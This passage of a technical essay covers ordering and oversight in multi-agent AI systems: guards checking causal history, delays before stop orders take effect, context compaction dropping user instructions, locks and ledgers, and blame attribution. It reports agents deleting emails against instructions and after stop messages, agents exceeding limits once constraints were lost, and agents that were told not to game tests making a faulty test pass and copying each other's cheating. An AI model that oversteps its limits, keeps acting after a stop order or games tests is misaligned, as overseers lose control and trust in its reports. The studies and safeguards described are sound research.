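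2. It updates its vector clock in the usual way.
3. It updates its own agent's variables, evaluates every part of the guard at the new event, and stores the results in its own agent's row.

For a local action or a sending, the software skips the comparison and simply does the rest.

T does not need to send its whole history, because "p since q" can be updated one event at a time. The condition is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and "p since q" was true at the previous event. T's software works this out and sends a single true-or-false value.

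In the merge example, suppose the patch stays the same throughout and T's status is "pending" at t1, "passed" at t2 and "failed" at t3. The second part of the guard is then true at t2 and false at t1 and t3.

| C's event | C's count for T beforehand | T's count in the message | C's row for T afterwards | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before c1 | 0 | – | None | Blocks |
| c1: C receives "passed" | 0 | 2 | Copied from t2 | Permits |
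| c2: C merges | 2 | – | Still from t2 | Permits |
| c3: C receives the failure report | 2 | 3 | Copied from t3 | Blocks |

The counts also protect against messages that arrive in the wrong order. If the failure report had arrived before "passed", C's count for T would already have been 3 when "passed" arrived with a count of 2. C's software would have kept the newer row and blocked the merge. A program that kept whichever status arrived last would have merged.

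Bollig proves that, immediately after every event, the software's computed value for a guard equals the guard's true value at that event in the message graph. Lean has checked this proof, including the definitions and the update procedure, but not the Python program that runs the guards or the finite tables where that program stores its rows. The theorem also assumes that each message delivers exactly the rows its sender attached, and it does not establish whether the guard is sensible.

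### A coding agent writes the guards

Bollig also tested whether a coding agent could write such guards from a short description. The agent, OpenAI's Codex running gpt-6-astra at a low reasoning setting, attempted two tasks three times each. It had a general guide to ZipperGen that contained no example of "since".

In the first task, one agent recorded the outcome of a coin toss. A meaningless token then passed through two other agents to a fourth, which had to report the outcome. The fourth agent could learn the outcome only from the rows attached to the messages. All three runs produced a correct guard.

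The second task was closer to the merge rule. The first agent recorded three status updates before the token set off. A pass stayed valid during further checks, a failure cancelled it, and a later pass restored it. In two runs, the coding agent looked up "since" in the software's documentation and got the guard right. In the third, it first wrote "Since" with a capital letter, which the validator rejected. It then put "since" outside the operator that refers to the first agent, so the guard checked the last agent's history instead. The last agent had seen only the final status, so a pass followed by a check would not have counted. The coding agent found this error with its own tests and corrected it.

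All three final guards gave the right answer for all 27 possible sequences of three updates. Six runs are too few to estimate an error rate, and neither task tested whether a result belonged to the right patch. But "since" is easy to misplace, and the resulting guard looks plausible, so a team should test its guards on every short history it can list.

### When a correct guard permits a bad merge

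The guard permits the merge even though T found the failure a second earlier. The guard is correct, because it accurately reflects what was visible to C, but a faulty patch still enters the main version. A better guard would not help, since C's events were the same as in the run with a good patch. The operator has to change what C hears before it acts, how long C may rely on what it hears, or what can happen after C acts.

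C could ask T for fresh confirmation. Suppose C is ready to merge at 12:00:10, T found the failure at 12:00:09, and messages take up to three seconds. C asks and waits, and the failure report arrives at 12:00:12, before any answer. If the patch is good, C waits up to six seconds plus the time T takes to respond.

This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because T could find a failure just after answering. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) points out that a check protects a later write only if the two form a single atomic step that nothing can interrupt. The repository could do this by storing the test status and checking it in the same step as the merge, but it would still miss a failure that T had not yet reported.

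Permissions can also expire. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, lets each permit have an expiry time. The software that carries out an action must check the permit at that moment and get a new decision if it has expired. If "passed" were valid for 60 seconds, C could not merge based on a week-old result, even if every later message from T had been lost. But C could still merge a few seconds after the pass.

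Expiry times are hard to set. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a permit may outlast its task or expire partway through. Short expiry times also lead to more approval requests, and tired users respond by granting broad permissions that the system saves.

The third remedy is to make the merge reversible. C merges at once and undoes the merge when the failure report arrives, so the faulty patch is in place for only two seconds. Anything that used the patch in that time may also need undoing. Every such event has c2 in its causal past, so the message graph shows where to look. Some effects cannot be undone, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of information that has already gone to outsiders. The operator can hold actions with such effects in a queue for a minute, so that late objections have time to arrive.

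For agents that take seconds over each step, a six-second wait before an irreversible action is a minor delay worth accepting. Reversal suits ordinary work that stays inside the system. Expiry mainly guards against lost messages and is worth having whichever of the other two an operator chooses.

### Stop orders and withdrawn approvals

A stop order is also a message, and it binds an agent only once it arrives. The same is true when someone withdraws an approval. An agent that acts after a person has pressed "stop", but before the order reaches it, has not disobeyed. The number of actions that a fleet completes in the meantime is its rate of action multiplied by the delay:

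actions completed = actions per second × delay in seconds

The delay includes the order's travel time, any time it spends in a queue, and the time until the agent's software next checks for new messages. If the order reaches agents at different times, the operator should do the calculation for each agent and add the results.

Wilson Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a fleet at the software company Cursor that made 10 million tool calls in a week while building a web browser. That is about 16.5 calls a second, or about 50 during a three-second delay and almost 1,000 during a one-minute delay. The fleet's output peaked at about 1,000 commits, or saved changes to the code, per hour. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports that a later system peaked at about 1,000 commits per second, a rate at which about 5,000 would go through during a five-second delay. Even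 at the speed of light, an order from the far side of the Earth would take long enough to arrive for about 67 more commits to go through.

It may not be enough for a message to reach the agent, because agents start work that continues without them. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that pausing, cancelling or timing out a run did not reliably prevent further effects in any of them. Five of the frameworks can ask for approval before an action, but in all five the request paused only its own branch, and an action in a parallel branch went ahead. When Khan had live models drive the unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not show up.

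*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual signs that a task has stopped can be misleading. For example, an agent places a job in a remote queue and reserves something with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's access token and sees the agent's process exit. Even though all three steps succeeded, a remote worker can still pick up the job and complete the reservation. In the Model Context Protocol and in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, cancellation is only a request to stop.

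Zhu and Wang's remedy is a fence, a check at the point where an action takes effect. Once the fence is in place, the tool or provider refuses anything that relies on the withdrawn permission, whichever agent or queue it comes from. In their tests, cancellation alone did not stop an action that was already scheduled, but the fence did. A fence cannot undo what the provider accepted earlier.

The order to raise the fence also has to arrive before it takes effect, but the operator needs to deliver it only to the repository, which then stops accepting merges. Telling 500 agents to stop merging would take 500 deliveries, some of them to agents in the middle of long model calls. With the fence, the delay in the formula is the time the order takes to reach the repository.

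Numbering permissions makes a fence simple to operate. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), each authorization carries the number of the current "authority epoch". When an operator moves from epoch 7 to epoch 8, the enforcement point rejects every authorization from epoch 7, and nobody has to list them. The number does not show whether the approved patch or file has changed, so the enforcement point also has to check its version. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* reports that software that checked only for withdrawn permissions passed every cancellation test but failed every test in which another session had changed the data.

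### Received messages can still be lost

In 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta AI, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting them anyway. In an explanation quoted by Simon Willison, she said the size of the inbox had triggered compaction, in which software shortens an agent's context, and that her instruction was lost in the process. She sent three messages between 6:01 and 6:03 pm telling the agent to stop, but it carried on. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records both failures.

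The two failures call for different evidence. A log of when each stop message entered the model's input would show whether the agent had received it before carrying on. The agent was certainly given the original instruction at the start, but that instruction was no longer in the model's input when the deletions began.

Agents must compact their context because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes an agent replacing its working state with a summary or a selection, which is all the model receives from then on. Vector clocks do not reflect the loss. If C received the failure report, lost it in compaction and then merged, the merge's vector would still have a 3 for T, and an investigator would conclude that C had ignored the warning.

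Halpern and Moses's framework lets us define what a process knows from its complete history, in which case it never forgets, or from its current state, in which case it may forget. An agent's causal past corresponds to the complete history, but the model decides from its current input.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the inbox failure with the open model gpt-oss-120b in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They told the agent not to act without permission, let its context grow past 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compacted it, and sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted emails in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary. When they repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

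Across a wider set of tests, the compaction methods kept an average of 17% of such instructions. They did much better with short contexts, keeping about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one dataset. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of shortening the context from the effect of losing the instructions. In four areas chosen because failures were common, agents overstepped their limits in 87% of runs when compaction left out the constraints, and in none when it kept them.

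The remedy is to store constraints outside the text that gets summarised. Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts users' instructions and adds them back after each compaction, preserving over 90% of them. Approvals and stop orders should have stronger protection, since a model may disregard even an instruction it can see. A guard like Bollig's provides this because its rows are stored in the software around the agent, which compaction does not alter. If C had received the failure report, the guard would block the merge whether or not the report was still in the model's context.

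The log should record each compaction as an event, with the summary it produced and the identifiers of any messages it kept in full. An investigator can then tell whether a warning never arrived, arrived but was lost in compaction, or was still in context when the model acted.

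## Ordering writes and approvals in shared state

A guard that checks an agent's causal past can stop the agent from acting without an approval, but it cannot stop two agents from using the same approval. Suppose a user approves a single merge, and the approval reaches two committers, C and D. Each checks its causal past, finds the approval and no record of its use, and merges. Both guards worked correctly, but the merges were concurrent, so neither was in the other's causal past.

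Two agents can overspend a $500 budget by each spending $400, or both book the same seat on a flight. To let only one succeed, the system has to put one action before the other, but happened-before leaves concurrent actions unordered. The system therefore needs a total order, at least for the operations on that resource.

### Which resources need a single order

Some shared data does not need an agreed order of writes. If two agents each add an item to a set of open tasks, the set ends up the same whichever addition comes first. Attiya, Enea and Román-Calvo (2025), in *Arbitration-Free Consistency is Available (and Vice Versa)*, prove for a broad class of data stores that a store can keep answering at every site, even when the sites cannot reach each other, if and only if its consistency rules never require choosing an order for concurrent operations.

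Agents need to agree on the order of spending from a budget only if more than one of them can spend from it. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency (Extended Version)* (2019) shows that an account with one owner needs no agreement between processes, while an account shared by k owners is as hard to build as a system that gets k processes to agree on one value.

Suppose two agents share an account holding $4, and agent 1 tries to withdraw $3 while agent 2 tries to withdraw $2. Only one withdrawal can succeed. The remaining balance is $1 if agent 1 withdrew first and $2 if agent 2 did, so both agents can tell from the balance which of them succeeded. Any system that handles a shared budget correctly can therefore also make two agents agree.

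An operator can avoid the problem by dividing the budget in advance. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), a group of agents cut off from the rest can spend only from its exclusive share. If C has $300 and D has $200, neither has to consult the other before spending, but D cannot make a $250 purchase even if C spends nothing.

It is risky for an orchestrator to reclaim a worker's share after a timeout and give it to another agent, because the worker's payment may still go through. The paper describes a case in which three actions took place under an authorisation for two, although every calculation looked right locally.

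### Lamport's lock with two committers

Lamport used his total order to build a lock, which only one process may hold at a time. He set three conditions:

1. A process that holds the lock must release it before another process can have it.
2. Processes get the lock in the order in which they requested it.
3. If every holder eventually releases the lock, every process that requests it eventually gets it.

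The order in condition 2 is happened-before, so either of two concurrent requests may go first.

A central scheduler that serves requests as they arrive can break condition 2. Suppose C sends the scheduler a request and then sends D a message, and D sends its own request after receiving the message. If D's request arrives first, D gets the lock, although C's request happened before D's.

Lamport's algorithm has no scheduler. It assumes that every message arrives and that messages from one process to another arrive in the order sent. Each process has a Lamport clock and its own copy of the queue of requests, and follows five rules:

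1. To request the lock, a process sends a timestamped request to every other process and adds it to its own queue.
2. A process that receives a request adds it to its queue and returns a timestamped acknowledgement.
3. To release the lock, a process removes its request from its queue and sends a release message to every other process.
4. A process that receives a release message removes the sender's request from its queue.
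5. A process has the lock when its request is first in its own queue and it has received a message with a later timestamp from every other process.

Suppose the lock is free, and C and D, whose clocks both read 7, request it at the same moment. Ties between timestamps go to C. In the table, C8 means C's request with timestamp 8.

| Step | C's clock | D's clock | C's queue | D's queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
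| Each sends a request | 8 | 8 | C8 | D8 |
| Each receives the other's request | 9 | 9 | C8, D8 | C8, D8 |
| Each sends an acknowledgement | 10 | 10 | C8, D8 | C8, D8 |
| Each receives an acknowledgement | 11 | 11 | C8, D8 | C8, D8 |
| C merges | 12 | 11 | C8, D8 | C8, D8 |
| C sends a release message | 13 | 11 | D8 | C8, D8 |
| D receives the release message | 13 | 14 | D8 | D8 |
| D merges | 13 | 15 | D8 | D8 |

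Without the wait in rule 5, both agents would merge immediately, because each agent's queue at first contains only its own request. Waiting for acknowledgements prevents this. D's messages arrive in order, so when C receives D's acknowledgement, which has timestamp 10, C already has any request that D made with a lower timestamp.

Each use of the lock takes three messages for every other process, or 27 messages in a group of ten.

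Any tie-break works as long as every agent uses the same one. If ties went to D, D would merge first and the lock would still be correct. But if each agent put itself first, both would merge at the same time.

The resulting order may differ from the order in real time. As in Lamport's telephone example, the later of two concurrent requests can have the lower timestamp. D could therefore get the lock first even if a user saw C ask first, and Lamport's conditions allow this.

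### From a lock to a shared ledger

Lamport points out that the same method can coordinate any system that one can describe as a state machine. A state machine has a set of states, a set of commands and a function that determines what each command does:

e(command, state) = new state

Every process keeps its own copy of the state and applies the commands from all processes in timestamp order. It can apply a command with timestamp T once it has received every command timestamped T or earlier from the other processes. For the lock, the state is the queue and the commands are requests and releases.

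For a budget, the state is the amount left. Suppose $500 remains, C issues "spend $400", D issues "spend $300", and both commands have the timestamp 8. If ties go to C, every copy of the ledger accepts C's payment, leaving $100, and rejects D's. If they go to D instead, every copy accepts only D's payment, leaving $200, so the copies agree and stay within budget under either rule.

Copies of the ledger must all give the same result for the same input, as must the copies that protect against Byzantine processes. An operator should therefore replicate the ledger and not the agents that send it commands.

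### When a process fails

In Lamport's method, a single failed process halts the whole system, a weakness he acknowledges. If T crashes, C never receives a later message from T and so can never take the lock, even if T had no use for it.

A timeout is not a safe remedy. Suppose D hears nothing from C for a minute, assumes C has crashed and takes the lock. If C was only waiting for a slow model call, both agents may merge.

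Consensus protocols such as Paxos and Raft solve this by requiring a majority of replicas instead of all of them. Typically, one replica acts as leader and proposes the next command. The command gets its place in the order once a majority of replicas have stored it, so a group of five can lose any two and continue. Any two majorities share at least one replica, so a new leader that consults a majority will find every command that an earlier majority stored.

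Each new leader has a higher number than the last. Once replicas have promised to follow leader 8, they reject proposals from leader 7, so an old leader that was only slow, not failed, cannot create a second order.

These protocols cannot guarantee a decision if messages may take arbitrarily long. When the network is bad enough, they stop making progress, but the replicas never settle on two different orders. The agents do not need to vote, so a fleet of 500 agents can use a ledger with five replicas, and the ledger keeps running if an agent crashes.

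### Why real-time order needs a serializer

Even with consensus, a replica that has fallen behind may return old data. An agent could read an approval from such a replica a minute after a user withdrew it and find it still marked as valid. Linearizability rules this out because it requires that if one operation ends before another begins, the earlier one comes first in the order.

Landers and Kramer argue that no single observer's view of the messages contains a global order. Part of their argument is that local orders can leave some pairs of operations unordered. A system might have one order for each file and another for each session, but neither would cover two writes to different files in different sessions. Adding more local orders does not help, so the global order has to come from something that covers every operation. Getting separate machines to agree on that order is the consensus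 problem.

Even a complete message graph does not show which of two concurrent operations, such as the approval and the deletion, happened first in time.

Landers and Kramer conclude that linearizability requires two systems: a store that holds the data and a serializer that every client's operations pass through in real time. The serializer can be a lock, a sequencer that numbers operations, or a round of consensus.

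A serializer can keep its order consistent with real time without a clock if clients wait for its replies. Suppose a user withdraws an approval and receives confirmation, and C then tries to use the approval. The serializer recorded the withdrawal before confirming it, so C's request must arrive later and get a later place in the order. The same wait would fix the central scheduler in Lamport's example. If C waited for the scheduler to confirm its request before writing to D, D's request could not arrive before C's.

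The claim that this takes two systems depends partly on how Landers and Kramer define a system. In their model, a system orders events using only its own message graph. If we add the serializer's requests and replies to the graph, the withdrawal happened before C's attempt in Lamport's ordinary sense. Under either description, all the operations have to go through one component in practice.

### The price in delay and availability

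Going through a serializer takes at least one round trip. If the serializer is 4,000 km away, the round trip takes at least 26.7 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum, or about 40 ms in fibre. A consensus protocol adds the time to reach a majority of replicas. These delays are small for an agent that takes two seconds per step.

Synchronised clocks can replace some of these messages, but then operations may have to wait. Landers and Kramer calculate the minimum wait as

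w = max(0, 2ε − d)

where ε is the largest error of any clock and d is the shortest real time between two operations that the system must keep in order. If the system only has to put causes before effects, d is at least the time the fastest message takes between sites. With clock errors of up to 4 ms and messages that take at least 13.3 ms, no wait is necessary. If the system has to respect real time for every pair of operations, d can be close to zero, which gives the same wait of about 8 ms as in Spanner.

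Losing the connection is a bigger problem than delay. During a network partition, a system that has to order concurrent operations must either refuse some requests or relax its order. It cannot always repair the order later, because, as Landers and Kramer prove, two separately ordered histories can combine into one only if they agree on every pair of events that both order. And if C and D each used the same approval on their own side of the partition, combining the records will not undo either merge.

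An agent that cannot reach the ledger should therefore hold back payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse, but it can keep reading, testing and drafting.

### Approvals that agents use twice

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how single-use tokens, which seem to solve the problem of the shared approval, can fail. A user confirms a $500 transfer, and the agent receives a token that works once. The transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. The issuer's records show only that the old token has been used, and it issues a new one. The agent then sends another $500, even though it has used each token only once.

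Xu and colleagues instead keep one permanent record for each confirmation and the exact action it covers. The record moves from "issued" to "prepared" to "committed". The move to "prepared" is atomic and works only if the record is still marked "issued", so if C and D both try, only one can succeed.

The software then calls the payment service with a key derived from the record. A retry uses the same key, so the service can return the earlier result instead of paying again. If the service ignores the key, the record still limits how many times an agent gets permission, but a retry after a lost reply may cause a second payment.

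The record also determines whether a withdrawal came in time, so nobody has to compare clocks. If the withdrawal reaches the ledger while the record is marked "issued", the action cannot begin. If the record is already marked "prepared", the action goes ahead.

In tests with three families of models and 282 high-risk actions, agents often repeated a call when they were unsure whether it had worked. When tokens were tracked only by their own identifiers, the issuer could still authorise the repeats. A version that kept all the details on a server and gave the agent only a reference worked as well as Xu and colleagues' own tokens, so the protection comes from the shared record, whatever form the token takes.

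### Agents that read, generate and then write

Databases have handled such conflicts for decades, but their transactions usually take milliseconds. An agent may read a file, generate text for several minutes and only then write. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many apparent failures of communication between agents are conflicts that occur between an agent's read and its write. In one of their examples, an agent reads a code file and writes a program that calls one of its functions, while another agent renames that function. Both agents complete their tasks correctly, but the program doesn't work.

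In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Sajjad Khan defines four ways in which such operations go wrong:

| Anomaly | What happens |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent reads an item and later writes something based on it, but another agent has changed the item in between |
| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool, but the tool is no longer available when the agent calls it |
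| Causal cascade | The system cancels an operation but keeps another that relied on its result |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent issues several calls in one order, and they take effect in another |

Suppose agent i reads an item at time rᵢ and finishes its operation at wᵢ. Stale generation occurs if agent j writes a value different from the one i read at a time wⱼ, where rᵢ < wⱼ < wᵢ. The flight booked for the old trip date is an example.

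Agents can also conflict without writing to the same item. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on a live cluster of servers where a faulty update had left several services running a bad version. Agent A listed the affected services and began repairing them. Agent B, which had to set up a trial copy of one service, copied the bad version before A had fixed it. A missed the copy because it had made its list before B made the copy.

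Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the bad version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the good version. Giving each agent its own items to write would not have prevented this, because the problem was what the agents had read.

### How often stale generation occurs

Khan measured how often stale generation occurred in three workloads, running 100 sessions of each with OpenAI's gpt-4o. The rate was 1% when a planner finished before an executor began, 35% when a reporter, a triager and an engineer worked on a support ticket, and 100% when an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either wrote to it. Khan designed the first workload to suppress stale generation and the third to guarantee it, so these figures show only how much the rate depends on how the work is organised.

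Khan also ran six scenarios modelled on the example code for popular agent frameworks. Stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions in the one scenario with a shared workspace, and in none of the 500 sessions across the other five. It was absent from 600 public records of agent runs, but few of those runs had agents that read shared data and then wrote to it.

A stale value does not always change an agent's decision. Khan gave agents the up-to-date value and checked whether they would have decided differently. The reviewer changed its decision in all 43 cases, the engineer in 18 of 33, and the editor in none of 100. In these cases, the agent had read an item that was still empty. A reviewer needs the missing text, but an editor can write a new definition without it.

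All the models in Khan's tests date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may arrange their work differently. But a better model does not remove the anomaly, because the data it has read does not include changes that someone makes afterward.

### What prevention costs

Locking prevents stale generation if an agent takes a lock before it reads and holds it until after it writes. Serializable snapshot isolation lets agents work without locks. When an agent tries to write, the store checks whether anything the agent read has changed. If so, the store rejects the write and the agent has to try again. In the server example, this check would have caught agent A's outdated list, provided the list counted as something A had read.

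Khan found that snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens than no protection on the planner's workload, with no clear increase on the other two workloads. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens as no protection with gpt-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both maximums came from the support-ticket workload.

Snapshot isolation uses more tokens as conflicts become more common, because each rejected write wastes the text the agent generated for it. In a stress test with gpt-4o-mini, token use rose almost in proportion to the rejection rate, with an increase of about 54% at a rate of 0.5. A lower-overhead form of snapshot isolation that checks only operations with something to write let stale generation through in 3% of support-ticket sessions.

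Khan's low costs also don't include the cost of finishing work that was dropped. When the editor and reviewer conflicted, both methods discarded the reviewer's change in every session. A team that needed the review would have to repeat it, which would add to the cost.

Lyu and colleagues found that preventing conflicts added much more overhead on ten workloads where conflicts were frequent. With locking, the agents were only 1.04 times as fast as when working one at a time, and they often deadlocked, each waiting for a lock that another held. Restarting an agent's whole task after a conflict took longer than working one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Without coordination, the agents were fast but passed only 13% of the trials.

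Lyu and colleagues' own system ranks the agents before they start. When an agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has already read, the lower-ranked agent gets a notice and redoes only the steps that depended on it. Notices never go the other way, because two agents could then keep undoing each other's work forever, for instance if one had to set x to half of y and the other had to set y to half of x. As with Lamport's tie-break, the ranking can be arbitrary, as long as any order of the tasks is acceptable.

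The system holds actions that cannot be undone, such as payments and emails, until every higher-ranked agent has finished. Compared with running one agent at a time, it was 1.4 times as fast, used 1.15 times as many tokens, and came within 5% on correctness. But it relies on each model to identify which notices matter, and DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model, got this wrong in 5% of trials.

### Lost updates in deployed software

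A simpler fault, the lost update, occurs when one write wipes out another. Khan reproduced one in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. Users saw a to-do list while the agent was working, but it disappeared when the run ended. A later step had sent an update with nothing in the to-do field, and the framework by default let the last write replace the whole list.

A total order would not have protected the list, because the harmful write did come last. To fix the problem, the developers added a rule for merging updates, which kept both items in Khan's test. The rule then conflicted with another component that defined the same field differently.

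Khan found the same kind of loss in Letta, a platform where agents can share a block of memory. Four agents running gpt-4o each added a step to a shared plan at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of their 24 additions disappeared. Letta's documentation warns of this and advises giving each agent its own section. If the order of the steps does not matter, a merge rule would also keep every addition, without a serializer.

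### Which anomalies causal tracking prevents

Causal tracking is enough to prevent causal cascades. For each operation, Khan's software records every earlier operation whose results that operation used, directly or indirectly. When the system cancels an operation, it also cancels every operation whose record includes the cancelled one. Cancelling an operation cannot recall an email it has already sent, so irreversible actions should wait until a cancellation is no longer likely.

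Khan tested this in 600 sessions with three small models (gpt-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.2). A planner wrote a plan, an executor acted on it, and a supervisor could then retract the plan. Supervisors retracted it in 120 sessions. The executor's result always survived the retraction without causal tracking and never survived with it. The software's design guarantees this outcome, so the test shows that the method works with live agents but not how often they need it.

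Causal tracking cannot prevent stale generation, because the change an agent missed is not in its causal past, so the agent cannot detect the conflict from anything it has received. To prevent it, the store has to put both agents' operations in one order and check for changes in the same atomic step as the write.

Phantom tools need a similar check, in which the list of tools orders each call relative to any change to that tool. Khan's alternative is to let an agent keep using the version it saw when it started. That is reasonable for a routine upgrade, but not if somebody withdrew the tool because it was dangerous.

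Reordered tool effects are easier to prevent, because the agent has already put its calls in order and the software only has to follow that order. In the LangGraph test, Khan replaced the standard component with one that waits for each call to finish before starting the next. Each effect then happened before the next, and the reordering disappeared. This is slower, since five two-second calls take ten seconds in sequence instead of two in parallel. Calls that don't depend on each other, such as separate web searches, can still run in parallel.

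## Tracing an outcome back to the agents that contributed

Suppose the patch that C merged brings down a service, and the operator wants to know which agents contributed. The events that could have contributed are the four in the merge's causal past (o1, t1, t2 and c1).

### Clearing an agent

The failure report, t3, is not on the list, so C did not ignore it when merging the patch. The same reasoning clears any agent with no event on the list. If a fourth agent spent the morning editing documentation, and no chain of messages led from it to the merge, the investigator can rule that agent out without reading its log.

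This works only if the log covers every channel between the agents and its entries are accurate. An investigator who clears an agent should therefore say which channels the log covers and which component wrote the entries.

The answer also depends on which event the investigator starts from. Suppose C deploys the patch to users a minute after merging it, and has received the failure report by then. The report is in the causal past of the deployment, so C could have known about the failure when it deployed the patch, though not when it merged it.

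A list of events also leaves out failures to act. Perhaps O should have told C to wait for the further tests. No entry records the message that O never sent, so the investigator has to compare the log with each agent's instructions.

### How fast the list grows

Four candidates are easy to check, but a fleet whose agents exchange many messages produces far more. Suppose 243 agents work in rounds. Each round, every agent takes one turn, in which it reads its new messages, does some work and writes to two others. Each agent also receives two messages per round.

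Suppose each agent receives messages from two others every round, and one agent does something harmful in round 20. Three turns in round 19 could have influenced it: the agent's own and those of the two agents that wrote to it. If the senders never overlap, nine turns in round 18 could have influenced those three. The number keeps tripling, to 3ᵏ turns k rounds back, until every agent in the fleet is included.

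| Round | Turns in the causal past | Turns outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3 | 240 |
| 18 | 9 | 234 |
| 17 | 27 | 216 |
| 16 | 81 | 162 |
| 15 and each earlier round | 243 | 0 |

The causal past contains 3,765 of the 4,617 earlier turns, or 82%. If the harm came in round 100 instead, the share would be 96%. When agents choose recipients at random, some senders overlap, so reaching the whole fleet usually takes two or three more rounds.

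In such a fleet, the causal past rules out only recent turns. It doesn't rule out any agent, because every agent took part in round 15.

### Influence, causation and responsibility

An event in the causal past could have influenced the outcome. It was an actual cause if the outcome would have been different without it. An agent, or the person who set it up, is responsible only if they also failed to do what their role required.

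If the orchestrator O had never sent the patch to T, C would not have merged it, so O's first message, o1, was an actual cause of the merge. But O did nothing wrong by asking for a test.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents looking for the two US presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error passed into the final answer. Both the program's output and the misreading are in the answer's causal past, but only the misreading was a mistake.

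### Replaying a run with one message changed

To test whether T's "passed" message caused the merge, an investigator can restore the system to a consistent cut just before C received it, change the message to "still testing" and let the agents continue. The tool in Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) runs such tests by changing one step, rerunning everything after it and measuring how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses similar interventions to find small repairs that turn a failed run into a successful one.

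A single replay proves little, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The investigator can reuse the recorded outputs up to the change, but the models have to generate everything after it again, so the outcome might differ even if the change had no effect.

The remedy is to run many replays with the changed message and many with the original. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work that uses replays of the original action as a placebo. Suppose C merges in 90% of replays with "passed" and in 30% with "still testing". The "passed" message then raises the chance of a merge by 60 percentage points. With 20 replays of each kind, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 24 points, and with 100 of each it is about 11.

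These figures describe what tends to happen, while the operator wants to know about one particular merge. If "passed" never stops a merge that would otherwise go ahead, the probability that this merge depended on it is

(0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9 = 2/3

There is a one-in-three chance that C would have merged anyway, and more replays would not reduce it.

Changing one message at a time can also miss redundant causes. Suppose a second tester, S, also sends "passed", and C needs only one pass. Removing either message alone doesn't change the outcome, so neither appears to have contributed. Shah's tool can split the credit using Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every possible order of adding the steps. T's message changes the outcome only when it is added before S's, so T and S get half each. They would also get half each if C needed both passes, so an investigator should report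 the results of the individual replays along with the shares.

Some failures have no decisive step that replay could find. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs by agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. They looked for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 runs (11%) contained such a change. In the others, the agent stopped when it could still have reached the goal.

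Even a clear replay result does not settle which agent was responsible. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, consider an agent that invents a fact and a verifier that should catch it but does not. They assign the failure to the verifier, because the run could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. If responsibility instead went to the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run, the agent that invented the fact would be responsible. The operator needs to choose between such rules before an incident, when nobody yet knows which agent would be held responsible under each.

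### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered, controlled experiments, involving 20,111 agents, on whether agents learn to cheat from each other. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

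In one experiment, Vaid ran 12 networks of 256 agents for five rounds. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

In a message graph, the neighbour's cheating would come before the agent's own, but that order does not prove that the agent copied it. Neighbours shared the same problem and instructions, which could have led them to cheat independently. Another experiment showed that seeing honest teammates fail also encouraged cheating. When agents saw six failing teammates, 14% cheated, while none of those who saw an empty record did.

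Agents also cheated when they had nobody to copy. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced this largely to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when they saw this sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they didn't. The sentence was a common cause that nobody could have found by examining the messages between agents.

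Vaid established copying by controlling what the record contained. When the record went from no accepted cheats to one, the cheating rate rose from 44% to 96% for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. In a separate experiment with gpt-5.6-luna, Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, and copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid chose what changed, so a shared problem or prompt cannot explain the differences in cheating.

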